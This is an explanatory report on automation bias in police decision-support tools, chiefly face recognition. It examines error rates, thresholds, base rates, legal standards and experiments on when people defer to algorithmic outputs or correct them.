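# Automation bias and functional autonomy in police decision-support tools: why officers may defer to algorithmic outputs

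## What do police decision-support tools tell an officer?

Police decision-support tools are software that gives an officer a score, a match, an alert or a recommendation, while the officer formally makes the decision. Police forces use them to identify people from their faces, estimate how dangerous a person is, choose where to patrol and, more recently, draft and translate text. The officer usually had no part in producing the output and often cannot see how it was produced, but must decide whether to act on it.

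The Metropolitan Police in London use live face recognition. A camera in the street films passers-by, software compares each face with a watchlist of wanted people, and officers nearby get an alert when a face closely resembles one on the list. Officers stopped a man named Thompson as a supposed match. According to the South West Londoner, a local news site, they held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents to prove that he was not the man on the list. He has since brought a legal challenge. Psychologists use the term automation bias for following an automated output without giving due weight to other evidence. Judging whether that happened in a stop like this one requires knowing how strongly an alert indicates a true match.

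### From the output to the decision

In a retrospective face search, the officer starts with a picture of an unknown person, such as a CCTV still or a social media photo. Software compares this probe image with a database and returns a candidate list of the most similar faces. British forces search the Police National Database, which the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes as a national intelligence system for sharing information between forces. It holds more than 19 million custody photos, according to Wilding and Boffey's investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The UK Parliament's science and technology office, POST, counted 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024. In the United States, at least 3,750 state and local agencies report using face recognition, according to *Accuracy and Fairness of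 Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025).

Police must then decide whether any face on the list belongs to the person in the probe image, and whether to treat that person as a lead. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognise low-resolution faces, treats the first decision as a second, much smaller search, which the examiner runs by eye. The examiner can pick the right face, pick a wrong one, or pass over the right one. An investigator may then show a witness a line-up that places the chosen person's photo among photos of people known to be innocent. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) notes that the witness's choice appears to have been the only evidence in many of the known wrongful arrests.

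A live alert leaves the officer far less time, because they have to decide whether to stop someone who is walking past. According to POST, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales had live systems by March 2026. A few forces also use a phone app that returns a short list of possible identities when an officer photographs someone who cannot or will not give a name.

Other tools give a risk level. Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending, and custody officers used the result when deciding whom to offer a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. Spain's VioGén system grades the risk that a victim of partner violence faces, and police use the grade to decide on protection. Sometimes the output is only a warning. Muir and O'Connell (2025), in *Policing and Artificial Intelligence*, imagine an emergency call from a woman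 whose stalker is in the next street. Software transcribes the call as she speaks, finds that the man holds a firearms licence and alerts the call handler, who has to decide how fast to send officers. Several of the nine British forces that answered their survey said they were already using or considering automated triage and risk management.

A map of predicted crime shows where software forecasts offences, and a supervisor decides where to send patrols. Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, explain that such forecasts rest on past records of crime and policing, so offences that victims seldom report hardly appear. The map also depends on how the analyst calculates crime rates. The streets around a railway station look much more dangerous if the analyst divides crimes by the number of residents than by the number of people who pass through.

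The newest kind of output is generated text. Axon, an American supplier of body cameras, sells a product that drafts an officer's report from the camera's audio. Muir and O'Connell describe an app that would translate a distressed woman's Urdu through an officer's earpiece. The officer decides whether to sign the report or rely on the translation. Neither output comes with a score, and incorrect sentences are as fluent as correct ones.

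### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Face recognition is the best-measured case. The software turns each face into a string of numbers, called a template, and computes a similarity score for how close two templates are. The score is easy to misread as a probability, but 0.8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance that the two pictures show the same person. Each algorithm has its own scale. The Cognitec algorithm that currently searches the Police National Database has thresholds between 0 and 1, while the Idemia algorithm that the Home Office plans to use gave scores from about 1,000 to almost 19,000 in tests.

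A threshold is the score below which the system discards a candidate. Whoever sets it trades false positives (matches to the wrong person) against false negatives (failures to find someone who is in the database). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the Cognitec algorithm for the Home Office, measured both. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who had a photo in a database of about 180,000 images, and 3,914 searches for people who had none.

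| Threshold | False negatives: searches that missed the right person, who was in the database | False positives: searches that returned a wrong person, when the right one was absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

Lowering the match threshold from 0.85 to 0.75 finds two more of every hundred people searched for who are in the database. It also raises the share of searches for people not in the database that still produce a suspect, from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 8. Police do not always prefer a stricter threshold. According to Wilding and Boffey, British forces successfully lobbied to keep a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. To an investigator with no other leads, a longer list feels like more to work with, even when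 most of the added candidates are the wrong people.

### Why a search finds somebody who is not there

The software ranks every face in the database by its similarity to the probe image. If the offender has never been in custody, the top result is the stranger who looks most like him, and every other candidate on the list is also wrong. This happens in every such search unless the software applies a similarity threshold, which prevents it only when no stranger scores high enough.

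A larger database makes this problem worse because the best-matching stranger is likely to look more like the person being searched for. Adensamer and Klausner make the same point about fingerprint and DNA databases, where a search can turn up suspects even when the true perpetrator is not in the database. Face databases have grown far larger than the one in the British test. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* gives a range from tens of millions of images to more than 70 billion.

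The chance that a candidate is the right person therefore depends on how likely it was, before the search, that the right person was in the database. As a hypothetical example, a force runs 1,000 searches at the 0.80 threshold with the error rates in the table. If half of the people sought are in the database, about 495 searches find the right person and about 14 return only strangers. If one in twenty is in the database, about 50 searches find the right person and 26 return only strangers, so a third of the searches that return any candidates return only the wrong people. The software, threshold and scores are the same in both cases, so an officer cannot tell from the list which case applies.

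### What a tiny error rate means on a busy street

The same effect is stronger with live cameras, because nearly everybody who walks past is not on the watchlist. In another example with invented numbers, 50,000 people pass a camera, and 10 of them are on the list. The system detects 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others.

- Others who pass: 50,000 − 10 = 49,990
- False alerts: 49,990 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 5
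- Correct alerts: 8
- Share of alerts that are false: 5 ÷ 13 ≈ 38 per cent

A supplier could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent even when more than one in three alerts are for people who are not on the watchlist. The advertised rate is the share of scanned faces that wrongly trigger an alert. An officer deciding what to do about the person in front of her needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong.

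Official figures often give false alerts as a share of all faces scanned. On 9 January 2026, cameras in North End, Croydon, scanned an estimated 7,720 faces and produced nine alerts, one of them false. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the Metropolitan Police's log of its live facial recognition deployments, gives the false alert rate for that day as 0.01 per cent, although 11 per cent of the alerts were false.

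That day was unusual, and the force's overall record is much better than the invented example. According to POST, 2,067 of its 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct. About 1 in 200 was false, so an officer in London today has good reason to take an alert seriously. The South West Londoner, citing deployment records, reports that the false share fell from 87.5 per cent in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025.

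How far an officer can trust an alert varies between deployments. In a six-month pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, almost half a million people passed and the system gave one false alert, according to the police press release in Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* gives the force's count of more than 170 arrests. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, cites a newspaper report that the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones. The two systems had similarly low rates of false alerts per face. However, nearly every alert in Croydon was right, while the only alert at the stations was wrong, either because few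 wanted people passed or because the cameras missed them.

### How accurate face recognition is, and on which pictures

Facial recognition algorithms now perform very well in laboratory tests. With no threshold, the Cognitec algorithm put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the planned replacement, with a suitable threshold, produced no false positives and missed no one it should have found. The psychologists Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray, in a 2026 article for the University of Reading, report that the 16 leading algorithms in the American government's tests miss fewer than 1 per cent of the people they should find, with false positives held at 0.3 per cent. People do far worse on comparable tasks, with error rates of up to 34 per cent on standard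 tests of matching two photos.

The British tests used clear probe images, however. These came from 401 volunteers, mostly from acting and extras agencies, with some police cadets. They included custody-style portraits, phone and camera photographs, and selfies. All were in focus and showed the whole face, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, though lighting varied and some people wore sunglasses or hats. They were much clearer than a blurred figure filmed by a shop's ceiling camera. The laboratory warns that real probe images vary in quality and that a force may have to adjust its threshold to suit them.

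It is harder to say how much accuracy drops on poor-quality images. *Peepers & Pixels* describes the image faults that raise error rates as well understood and typical of surveillance footage. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* finds the existing research unclear on how errors vary with the type and degree of poor quality. A detective with a grainy still therefore cannot assume that the 99.9 per cent figure applies.

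Error rates also differ by race and sex. At a threshold of 0.80, the Cognitec algorithm returned a wrong candidate in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people who were not in the database, compared with 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. The rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men. Part of the explanation, according to a slide presentation by NIST, the American standards institute that runs the government tests, is that a system applies one fixed threshold to everybody, although the scores of different groups are distributed differently around it. At a threshold of 0.90, there were no false positives for any group, but the algorithm then found 87 per cent of the Black people in the database, compared with 91 per cent of the white people and 98 per cent of the Asian people.

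The Idemia algorithm showed no such differences at its best thresholds. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no statistically significant differences for a live Corsight system at two of the settings. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that on London's streets, eight of the ten false alerts in the Metropolitan Police's annual report concerned people from Black ethnic backgrounds. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, and ten cases are indeed too few to establish much in either direction. Street figures also leave out the wanted people whom the cameras missed, because nobody can count them.

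### What the law asks of the officer

In the United States, an officer needs reasonable suspicion to stop somebody briefly and probable cause to arrest them. Under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), reasonable suspicion requires more than a hunch. The officer must be able to state specific facts that point towards a crime. Probable cause is a higher standard, requiring facts that would lead a reasonably careful person to believe that this individual committed an offence. It is still well below the standard of proof at trial, and the Supreme Court declined to express it as a percentage in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003). In England and Wales, an arrest without a warrant and most street searches require reasonable grounds for suspicion. The officer must actually suspect the person, and the facts must justify that suspicion. Such an arrest must also be necessary.

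A similarity score measures how alike two pictures are, so it cannot settle any of these questions alone. The chance that the pictures show the same person depends on the image, the threshold, the size of the database and how likely the right person was to be in it. The legal assessment also depends on all the facts together, so identity documents, a wrong height or a solid alibi count against a match however high the score.

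Even a correct match establishes only who somebody is. Other evidence has to establish whether that person did anything, such as a warrant behind the watchlist entry or footage of the offence. Police practice partly reflects this. At Tooting Broadway on 26 March 2026, the Metropolitan Police logged 15 alerts, all correct. Officers made two arrests, recorded one other outcome and took no action on the remaining 12.

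Risk levels and crime maps do even less to meet the legal test. A high risk level predicts what someone may do, based on how people with similar records behaved, whereas an arrest needs grounds that concern a particular offence. A crime map marks a place, and most people on a marked street are there for ordinary reasons.

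## What is automation bias, and when is deference a mistake?

Acting on a live face recognition alert is usually sensible in London, where nearly all alerts are correct. It is harder to defend when other evidence contradicts the alert, as Thompson's identity documents did. Automation bias is the failure to give such evidence due weight, and it can occur when a tool produces no alert as well as when it produces one. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it more loosely as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Their definition does not specify how much reliance is too much, which is hard to judge when a tool is usually right.

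Deference is a broader term than automation bias. An officer defers when she adopts a tool's output instead of her own assessment, whether or not the output is right, and she may have good reason to.

The stricter definition of automation bias comes from aviation psychology. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) traced the errors they studied to "the use of automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. These errors take two forms. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it, as when a detective arrests the top candidate from a face search although the man in the footage is visibly taller. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a call handler treats a call as routine because the software raised no firearms warning, although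 the caller has just said that the man outside has a gun.

Both definitions of error depend on there being other evidence. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, make this part of the concept of automation bias. If two pilots follow the same wrong navigation instruction, and only one of them has flight instruments that visibly contradict it, only that pilot shows automation bias. They count information as evidence only if a person with the expertise the role requires could get it without unreasonable time or work, and could recognise it as contradictory if she made a proper effort.

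Jovchevski and colleagues discuss reports that Israeli military analysts spent only seconds approving targets generated by a system called Lavender. Other writers call this automation bias, but Jovchevski and colleagues call it wrongful use of the system, arguing that analysts without time to verify a target cannot have neglected to do so. By the same reasoning, a police force that gives an operator three seconds per alert is itself responsible for many of the resulting errors. Psychologists tend to use the term "automation bias" more broadly. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey list workload and time pressure among the conditions that affect how much of it occurs. A study that finds more automation bias among hurried people may therefore be measuring errors that Jovchevski and colleagues would blame on whoever set the pace.

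### Other ways of misjudging a tool

Several other habits of mind can produce the same wrong arrest or missed warning. The police examples in this table are invented.

| Term | What the person does | Police example |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Stops monitoring a system that has worked well, and so misses its failures | A camera operator stops checking the video feed and does not notice that rain has blurred the lens |
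| Anchoring | Starts from a first figure or suggestion, whatever its source, and adjusts too little | A custody officer sees a "high" risk level, reads a reassuring file and settles on "moderate", although the file alone would have led her to "low" |
| Confirmation bias | Seeks out or credits evidence for what he already believes | A detective who suspects a man checks whether he could have reached the scene but never rings his alibi witness |
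| Algorithm aversion | Discounts software after seeing it make a mistake, even though it outperforms people | An officer who once stopped the wrong person ignores later alerts, nearly all of which are correct |
| Selective adherence | Follows advice mainly when it agrees with what she already believed | A sergeant accepts crime forecasts for an estate she considers rough and ignores them for streets she considers quiet |

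Complacency is the hardest of these to separate from automation bias. Zerilli (2019), in *Algorithmic decision-making and the control problem*, describes a complacent operator as one who assumes the system is infallible and stops watching it. An operator with automation bias trusts the system so much that they ignore other sources of information, including their own senses. The distinction is clear for someone who monitors a machine all day, but less clear for an officer who accepts a single match unchecked, because failing to check the tool and failing to look at the other evidence are then the same omission.

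Confirmation bias often follows automation bias. A detective may accept a face match too readily and then read every ambiguous fact about the suspect as support for it. Whether the software caused the initial error depends on what the detective would have done if a colleague had suggested the same name. If he would have been just as easily persuaded, automation has little to do with the error.

Algorithm aversion and selective adherence are reasons not to assume that people generally defer to computers. Jovchevski and colleagues stress that people trust automated advice too much in some cases and too little in others, and experiments with public officials have tested for selective adherence. An officer who ignores correct alerts also makes mistakes, although they are less visible than a wrongful stop.

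### The founding experiments

To show that a tool causes errors, researchers need a comparison group that does the same task without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made that comparison in a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). The participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom flew with an automated aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

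Each student flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took constant attention. They also watched a set of gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events. For half the students, an automated aid announced events and recommended a response. It was right 88 times. Six times it gave no alert when the student should have acted, and six times it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate, so the right choice was to follow the instruments whenever they disagreed with the aid.

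| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The first row is the best evidence in the experiment. Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. Because the aid failed to announce these events, students overlooked things they would otherwise have seen. Commission errors could not be compared in this way, because students without an aid received no wrong instructions to follow. The rate was still high, with only one student following none of the six wrong instructions and almost half following five or six.

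In the NASA report's figures, students with the aid did better over the whole task than students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses where the aid was right and about 6 fewer where it was wrong. A tool can therefore cause errors and still reduce the total. The abstract of the published article emphasises that students without the aid outperformed those with it, but in the report's figures this is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

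In another experiment in the same report, 144 students flew a shorter version of the task, and crews of two made as many errors of both kinds as people flying alone. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen. Students taught about omission and commission errors followed 2.59 wrong instructions out of six, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

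Students flying for course credit have little at stake, so the results for professional pilots are stronger evidence. In a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, summarised by Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist, so some pilots would have picked the wrong engine even without the automated advice.

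In the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues had professional pilots fly scenarios with opportunities for both kinds of error. Trying to make some pilots feel accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only afterwards, and it may simply mean that careful people both feel responsible and check their instruments. More experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. By contrast, in a 2023 study of radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, the least experienced followed wrong advice from software most, although it reduced accuracy at every level of experience.

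The pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that had not been there but that they would have expected to see. A pilot's sincere account of having checked was therefore weak evidence that he had. The same may be true of an officer who recalls comparing two faces carefully, though the study did not test police.

The students in the flight task knew that their gauges were never wrong, so following the aid against a gauge was always a mistake. Police officers can't be as sure of their other evidence, because witnesses misremember and people carry forged documents. An officer who trusts an alert over a driving licence might therefore be weighing the evidence correctly.

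### Why people follow a wrong output

In a follow-up paper in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick favoured an explanation based on effort. Checking takes work and, if the tool is usually right, rarely changes anything. People therefore come to use the output as a substitute for looking, so nobody is checking when the tool fails. On this view, people can defer to a tool just to save effort, as they generally try to do, without believing that the computer knows better. In support, the researchers found only a weak link between believing that computers are superior and making commission errors. Their earlier experiments had found a strong link, but in those all the relevant information was easy to see. They concluded that as contrary evidence becomes harder to get, such beliefs matter less and effort matters more.

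Their first experiment does not fit this neatly. If the aid had reduced the students' work, they should have found the task easier or had more attention left for the joystick. But students with the aid reported the same effort and difficulty as those without it, and were no better at keeping the symbol on target.

Parasuraman and Manzey instead treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same attentional process. People shift their attention away from whatever the automation covers, often without deciding to. To test this, researchers need to know what a person looked at before accepting an output. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule in which an aid diagnosed faults. The readings needed to check a diagnosis stayed hidden until the participant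 clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds, so the clicks recorded which readings each participant had checked.

In two earlier studies by Bahner and colleagues, which used the same kind of task, 21 per cent of participants in one and 75 per cent in the other accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who accepted it had not checked every reading they needed. Among people who had, only a minority accepted the wrong diagnosis. This suggests that most commission errors in these studies came from not checking the readings, and few from misjudging them. People who had never seen the aid fail during training checked less. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses did. An officer in London, where false alerts are rare, may work for a long time without meeting one. If these results carry over to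 police officers, a very accurate system would give its users little practice in catching its mistakes.

Manzey and colleagues concluded that people can reach the same commission error in three ways. Some check incompletely, some see the contradiction but discount it, and others open the right reading but do not take in what it shows. A computer log showing that an officer opened a suspect's file therefore does not prove she noticed that the date of birth was wrong.

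The students and the pilots had several jobs at once, but Lyell and Coiera, in a 2017 review that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, also found automation bias in single tasks, including reading cancer scans and interpreting heart traces. An analyst who has nothing to do but compare faces may therefore be prone to it too.

The third explanation is excessive trust, which means relying on a system more than its abilities warrant. It can start before anyone has used the system. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in 2002, most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes increased participants' trust in it, even though they had learned that it had made twice as many errors as they had. This may be because people see an error with a known cause as an exception.

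The flight experiment gives this explanation mixed support. Students who thought the aid improved their accuracy, or that it took over responsibility for monitoring, made more errors of both kinds. But the students as a group underrated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94, and still followed most of its wrong instructions. The report also contradicts itself on whether individuals who distrusted the aid made fewer errors. Its table links higher estimates of the aid's failure rate with fewer errors, but its text states that the people who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest.

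These explanations can overlap. Parasuraman and Manzey themselves described complacency and automation bias as responses to overtrust, and a person who trusts a tool has a reason to attend to other things. The explanations differ in where the error occurs, and therefore in what might help. Showing an officer the contrary evidence should work if she would not have looked for it, but it will do little if she has already seen it and still trusts the tool.

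It is uncertain whether a police tool that recommends an action misleads people more than one that only reports a match, because two studies of other decision aids found different results. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots one of two aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One identified the type of icing, and the other also recommended what to do. Both improved decisions when they were right and worsened them when they were wrong, but the harm was greater with the aid that made recommendations. Manzey and colleagues tested 56 engineering students with three aids, ranging from a bare diagnosis to automatic repair, and found no such difference in automation bias.

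### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into weak and strong types. In the weak type, a person follows the output without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. In the strong type, the person knows of the contrary evidence and follows the output anyway. Suppose a custody record shows that the top candidate from a face search was in prison on the day of the robbery. A detective who arrests the candidate without opening the record shows weak bias, while one who reads and understands the record but arrests him anyway because the similarity score was so high shows strong bias.

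Their example of the weak form is a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated computer system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33.3 per cent and commission errors by 65.8 per cent compared with no advice, partly because the students looked at less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

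A 2025 study by Rosbach and colleagues provides evidence of the strong form of automation bias. Twenty-eight trained pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. Recording their initial estimates made deference much easier to detect. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with advice, the expert abandoned an independent assessment and adopted the AI's. Switching improved the estimate 29 times and made a correct one wrong 38 times, or in about 7 per cent of all estimates made with advice. Time pressure did not make these harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

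Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the two types deserve different moral judgements. Weak bias is a kind of negligence. The person intended no harm, but her role required her to check the available evidence, and by not doing so she exposed somebody else to an avoidable risk. In strong bias, the person did check the evidence, so she was not careless. Her fault is that she treated the system's answer as more authoritative than her own well-founded assessment simply because it came from the system.

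They give two reasons why this is troubling. It compromises her autonomy, because she acts against her own conclusion, and doing so habitually can weaken her sense that she is entitled to decide at all. It also conflicts with a duty to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high, a duty owed to the person affected by the decision. They concede that parts of the autonomy argument apply only to some cases. The duty of judgement matters more for policing, because the person under arrest suffers the consequences of the officer's deference.

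A sceptic can object that strong bias hardly exists. Someone who is unsure of her own estimate and knows that the software has a good record may be right to change her mind, and the pathology study did not control for the experts' confidence. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that low confidence does not make a system any more reliable. They imagine a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant with an irregular income to be creditworthy, while the software rates the applicant a high risk. The officer knows that the training data contain few people who work in this way, but he defers to the software because it has generally worked well for him. His lack of confidence does not excuse him, because he had a specific reason to distrust this output. A police officer who knows that an algorithm returns wrong candidates far more often for Black women, and still treats a match for a Black woman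 like any other, is in much the same position.

That reply works for people who know of a relevant weakness in the tool, but it is less convincing in the pathologists' case. Somebody who follows good advice will sometimes give up a right answer for a wrong one, so a single bad switch doesn't prove that she trusted the tool too much. The test is whether her switches do more harm than good overall, and the difference between 38 losses and 29 gains could easily be due to chance.

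Better support comes from a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which participants decided whether to cooperate with another player after studying that player's past behaviour. Among those who had judged the other player very likely to let them down, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, compared with 44 per cent when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to cooperate. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. The label alone influenced people who had already seen the contrary evidence and drawn the right conclusion from it, although a game between strangers differs greatly from an arrest.

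According to the South West Londoner, the officers in Thompson's case had his identity documents in front of them. If automation bias influenced them, it was the strong kind. But they might have had some reason to doubt the documents, and a news report isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably and clearly outperforms people at a task they cannot check, or could check only by spending an unreasonable amount of time. They also treat deference motivated by self-protection separately. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many doubted that risk assessment tools predicted behaviour well but preferred to use them because this made their decisions less risky for themselves. Someone who follows a tool for that reason does not overtrust it, even if the person affected by the decision notices no difference.

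### Why agreement proves nothing

Counting how often officers agree with a tool is not enough to identify automation bias, because officers who agree with it equally often may differ in how well they spot its mistakes. Suppose a tool gives a yes-or-no answer in 1,000 cases and is right in 900 of them. Two officers each override it, meaning they decide against its output, 50 times. The first officer overrides only wrong answers, so she corrects 50 errors. The second overrides at random. Since one answer in ten is wrong, he corrects about 5 errors and replaces about 45 right answers with wrong ones.

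| | Agreement with the tool | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | – | – | – | 100 |
| First officer | 95% | 50 | 0 | 100 − 50 = 50 |
| Second officer | 95% | 5 | 45 | 100 − 5 + 45 = 140 |

Both officers agree with the tool 95 per cent of the time, but the first halves the number of wrong decisions, while the second makes more of them than the tool would alone. The difference is appropriate reliance, which means following the tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A force that saw only the agreement rate might suspect both officers of rubber-stamping. If it then told them to override more often, and the second officer did so in the same random way, he would make even more mistakes.

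The example also shows when an officer should override the tool. In a yes-or-no case, an override is right exactly when the tool is wrong. If c of the 50 overrides correct the tool's errors, the other 50 − c introduce new ones, so the number of wrong decisions is (100 − c) + (50 − c), or 150 − 2c. This is below 100 only when c is more than 25, so overriding reduces errors only if the officer is right in more than half of her disagreements with the tool. If she has no evidence beyond the output itself, she should expect to be right in one in ten, so deferring is the better policy. Deferring is a mistake if she has, for example, a custody record showing that the suspect was in prison on the day of the crime, because she is then almost certain to be right.

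That threshold of one half assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. If wrongly arresting someone is worse than letting a suspect go for the moment, an officer should need less contrary evidence to reject a match.

An officer can also agree with an algorithm's output without deferring to it, by reaching the same conclusion independently. To tell the difference, researchers have to record her view before she sees the output, as Rosbach and colleagues did, or compare her with people who never see it, as Skitka did. They also need to know the right answer in every case. Police forces rarely know it, because if an officer wrongly dismisses a correct match and lets the person go, usually nobody finds out.

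## Do people correct face recognition systems when the systems are wrong?

Face-matching experiments can show whether deferring to a tool makes people more or less accurate, because researchers know the right answers and can measure how well people do without the tool. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five such experiments with 608 adults living in the UK, who were members of the public, not police officers or professional examiners.

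Each participant judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then 84 more. In the second round, most participants also saw a computer's answer of "same" or "different" for each pair, while a control group worked alone again. Half the pairs in each round showed the same person. The researchers asked participants to correct the computer when they thought it was wrong, and in four of the five experiments told them exactly how accurate it would be. The answers came from a real algorithm, but it had classified all 168 pairs correctly, so the researchers reversed some of its answers to create errors.

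| Version of the system | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Verdict and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Somewhat less accurate | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| The same, accuracy not disclosed | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Barely better than chance | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| The same, accuracy not disclosed | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
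| Wrong only on pairs people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Wrong only on pairs people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

The accurate systems raised people's scores by about 7 to 10 percentage points, but every group they helped still did worse than the system alone. In the first experiment, the system made 2 mistakes in 84 pairs, while the people using it made about 14. At least 12 of those must have been on pairs that the system had judged correctly. These participants therefore made far more mistakes by overriding the system when it was right than by following it when it was wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply do what the computer says.

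Wrong verdicts did mislead people, though. In the same experiment, accuracy on the wrongly labelled pairs fell by about 5 points when the photos showed the same person and by about 15 when they showed different people. These figures are rough because they come from only four pairs.

Carragher and Hancock expected people to outperform a system whose mistakes were obvious. In their last experiment, one group used a system that erred only on pairs of faces that about 90 per cent or more of earlier participants had judged correctly without help. The group could have scored 100 per cent by correcting the system's eight mistakes and accepting its other answers, but they scored 82.9 per cent. The system's wrong answers lowered accuracy even on these easy pairs, though by less than on hard ones. This is the clearest sign of automation bias in the five experiments, because almost anyone could have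 seen from the faces that the system was wrong.

The system that was right only 54.8 per cent of the time did not make people less accurate, even when they had not been told its accuracy. Carragher and Hancock suggest that people can gauge a system's accuracy to some degree as they use it, perhaps by noticing its mistakes on easy pairs. But the unchanged average doesn't prove that people ignored the system, because someone who followed it only when they would otherwise have guessed would have scored about the same.

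### Trust and the errors people let through

Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, repeated the test with 160 members of the American public and an easier set of faces. Participants judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with a system that was wrong about two of them. Their average accuracy rose from 82.2 per cent alone to 91.3 per cent with the system, below the system's own 95 per cent.

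The published averages imply that people corrected roughly 1.1 of the 2 wrong verdicts and overrode roughly 2.6 of the 38 right ones. Only about 3 in 10 overrides were therefore correct, and more than half would have to be correct for overriding to improve accuracy.

Before the second round, 130 participants said they trusted the system to help them and 30 said they did not. The typical gain was 10 points among those who trusted it and 6.25 among those who did not. On the two pairs where the system was wrong, however, the trusting group averaged 1.06 correct answers and the distrustful group 1.33. Without a verdict from the system, both groups averaged about 1.55 out of 2 on comparable pairs. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, and it rests on two pairs per person, but it shows that a force cannot judge its operators by total accuracy alone, because trusting operators may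 score higher overall and still catch fewer false matches.

Thirty-seven of the 160 participants beat the system by scoring above 95 per cent, and 15 of them made no mistakes. Eight others scored exactly 95 per cent by accepting all of the system's decisions. Those who at least equalled the system tended to be better than the rest at matching faces unaided. Participants' confidence in their own ability was not significantly related to their accuracy.

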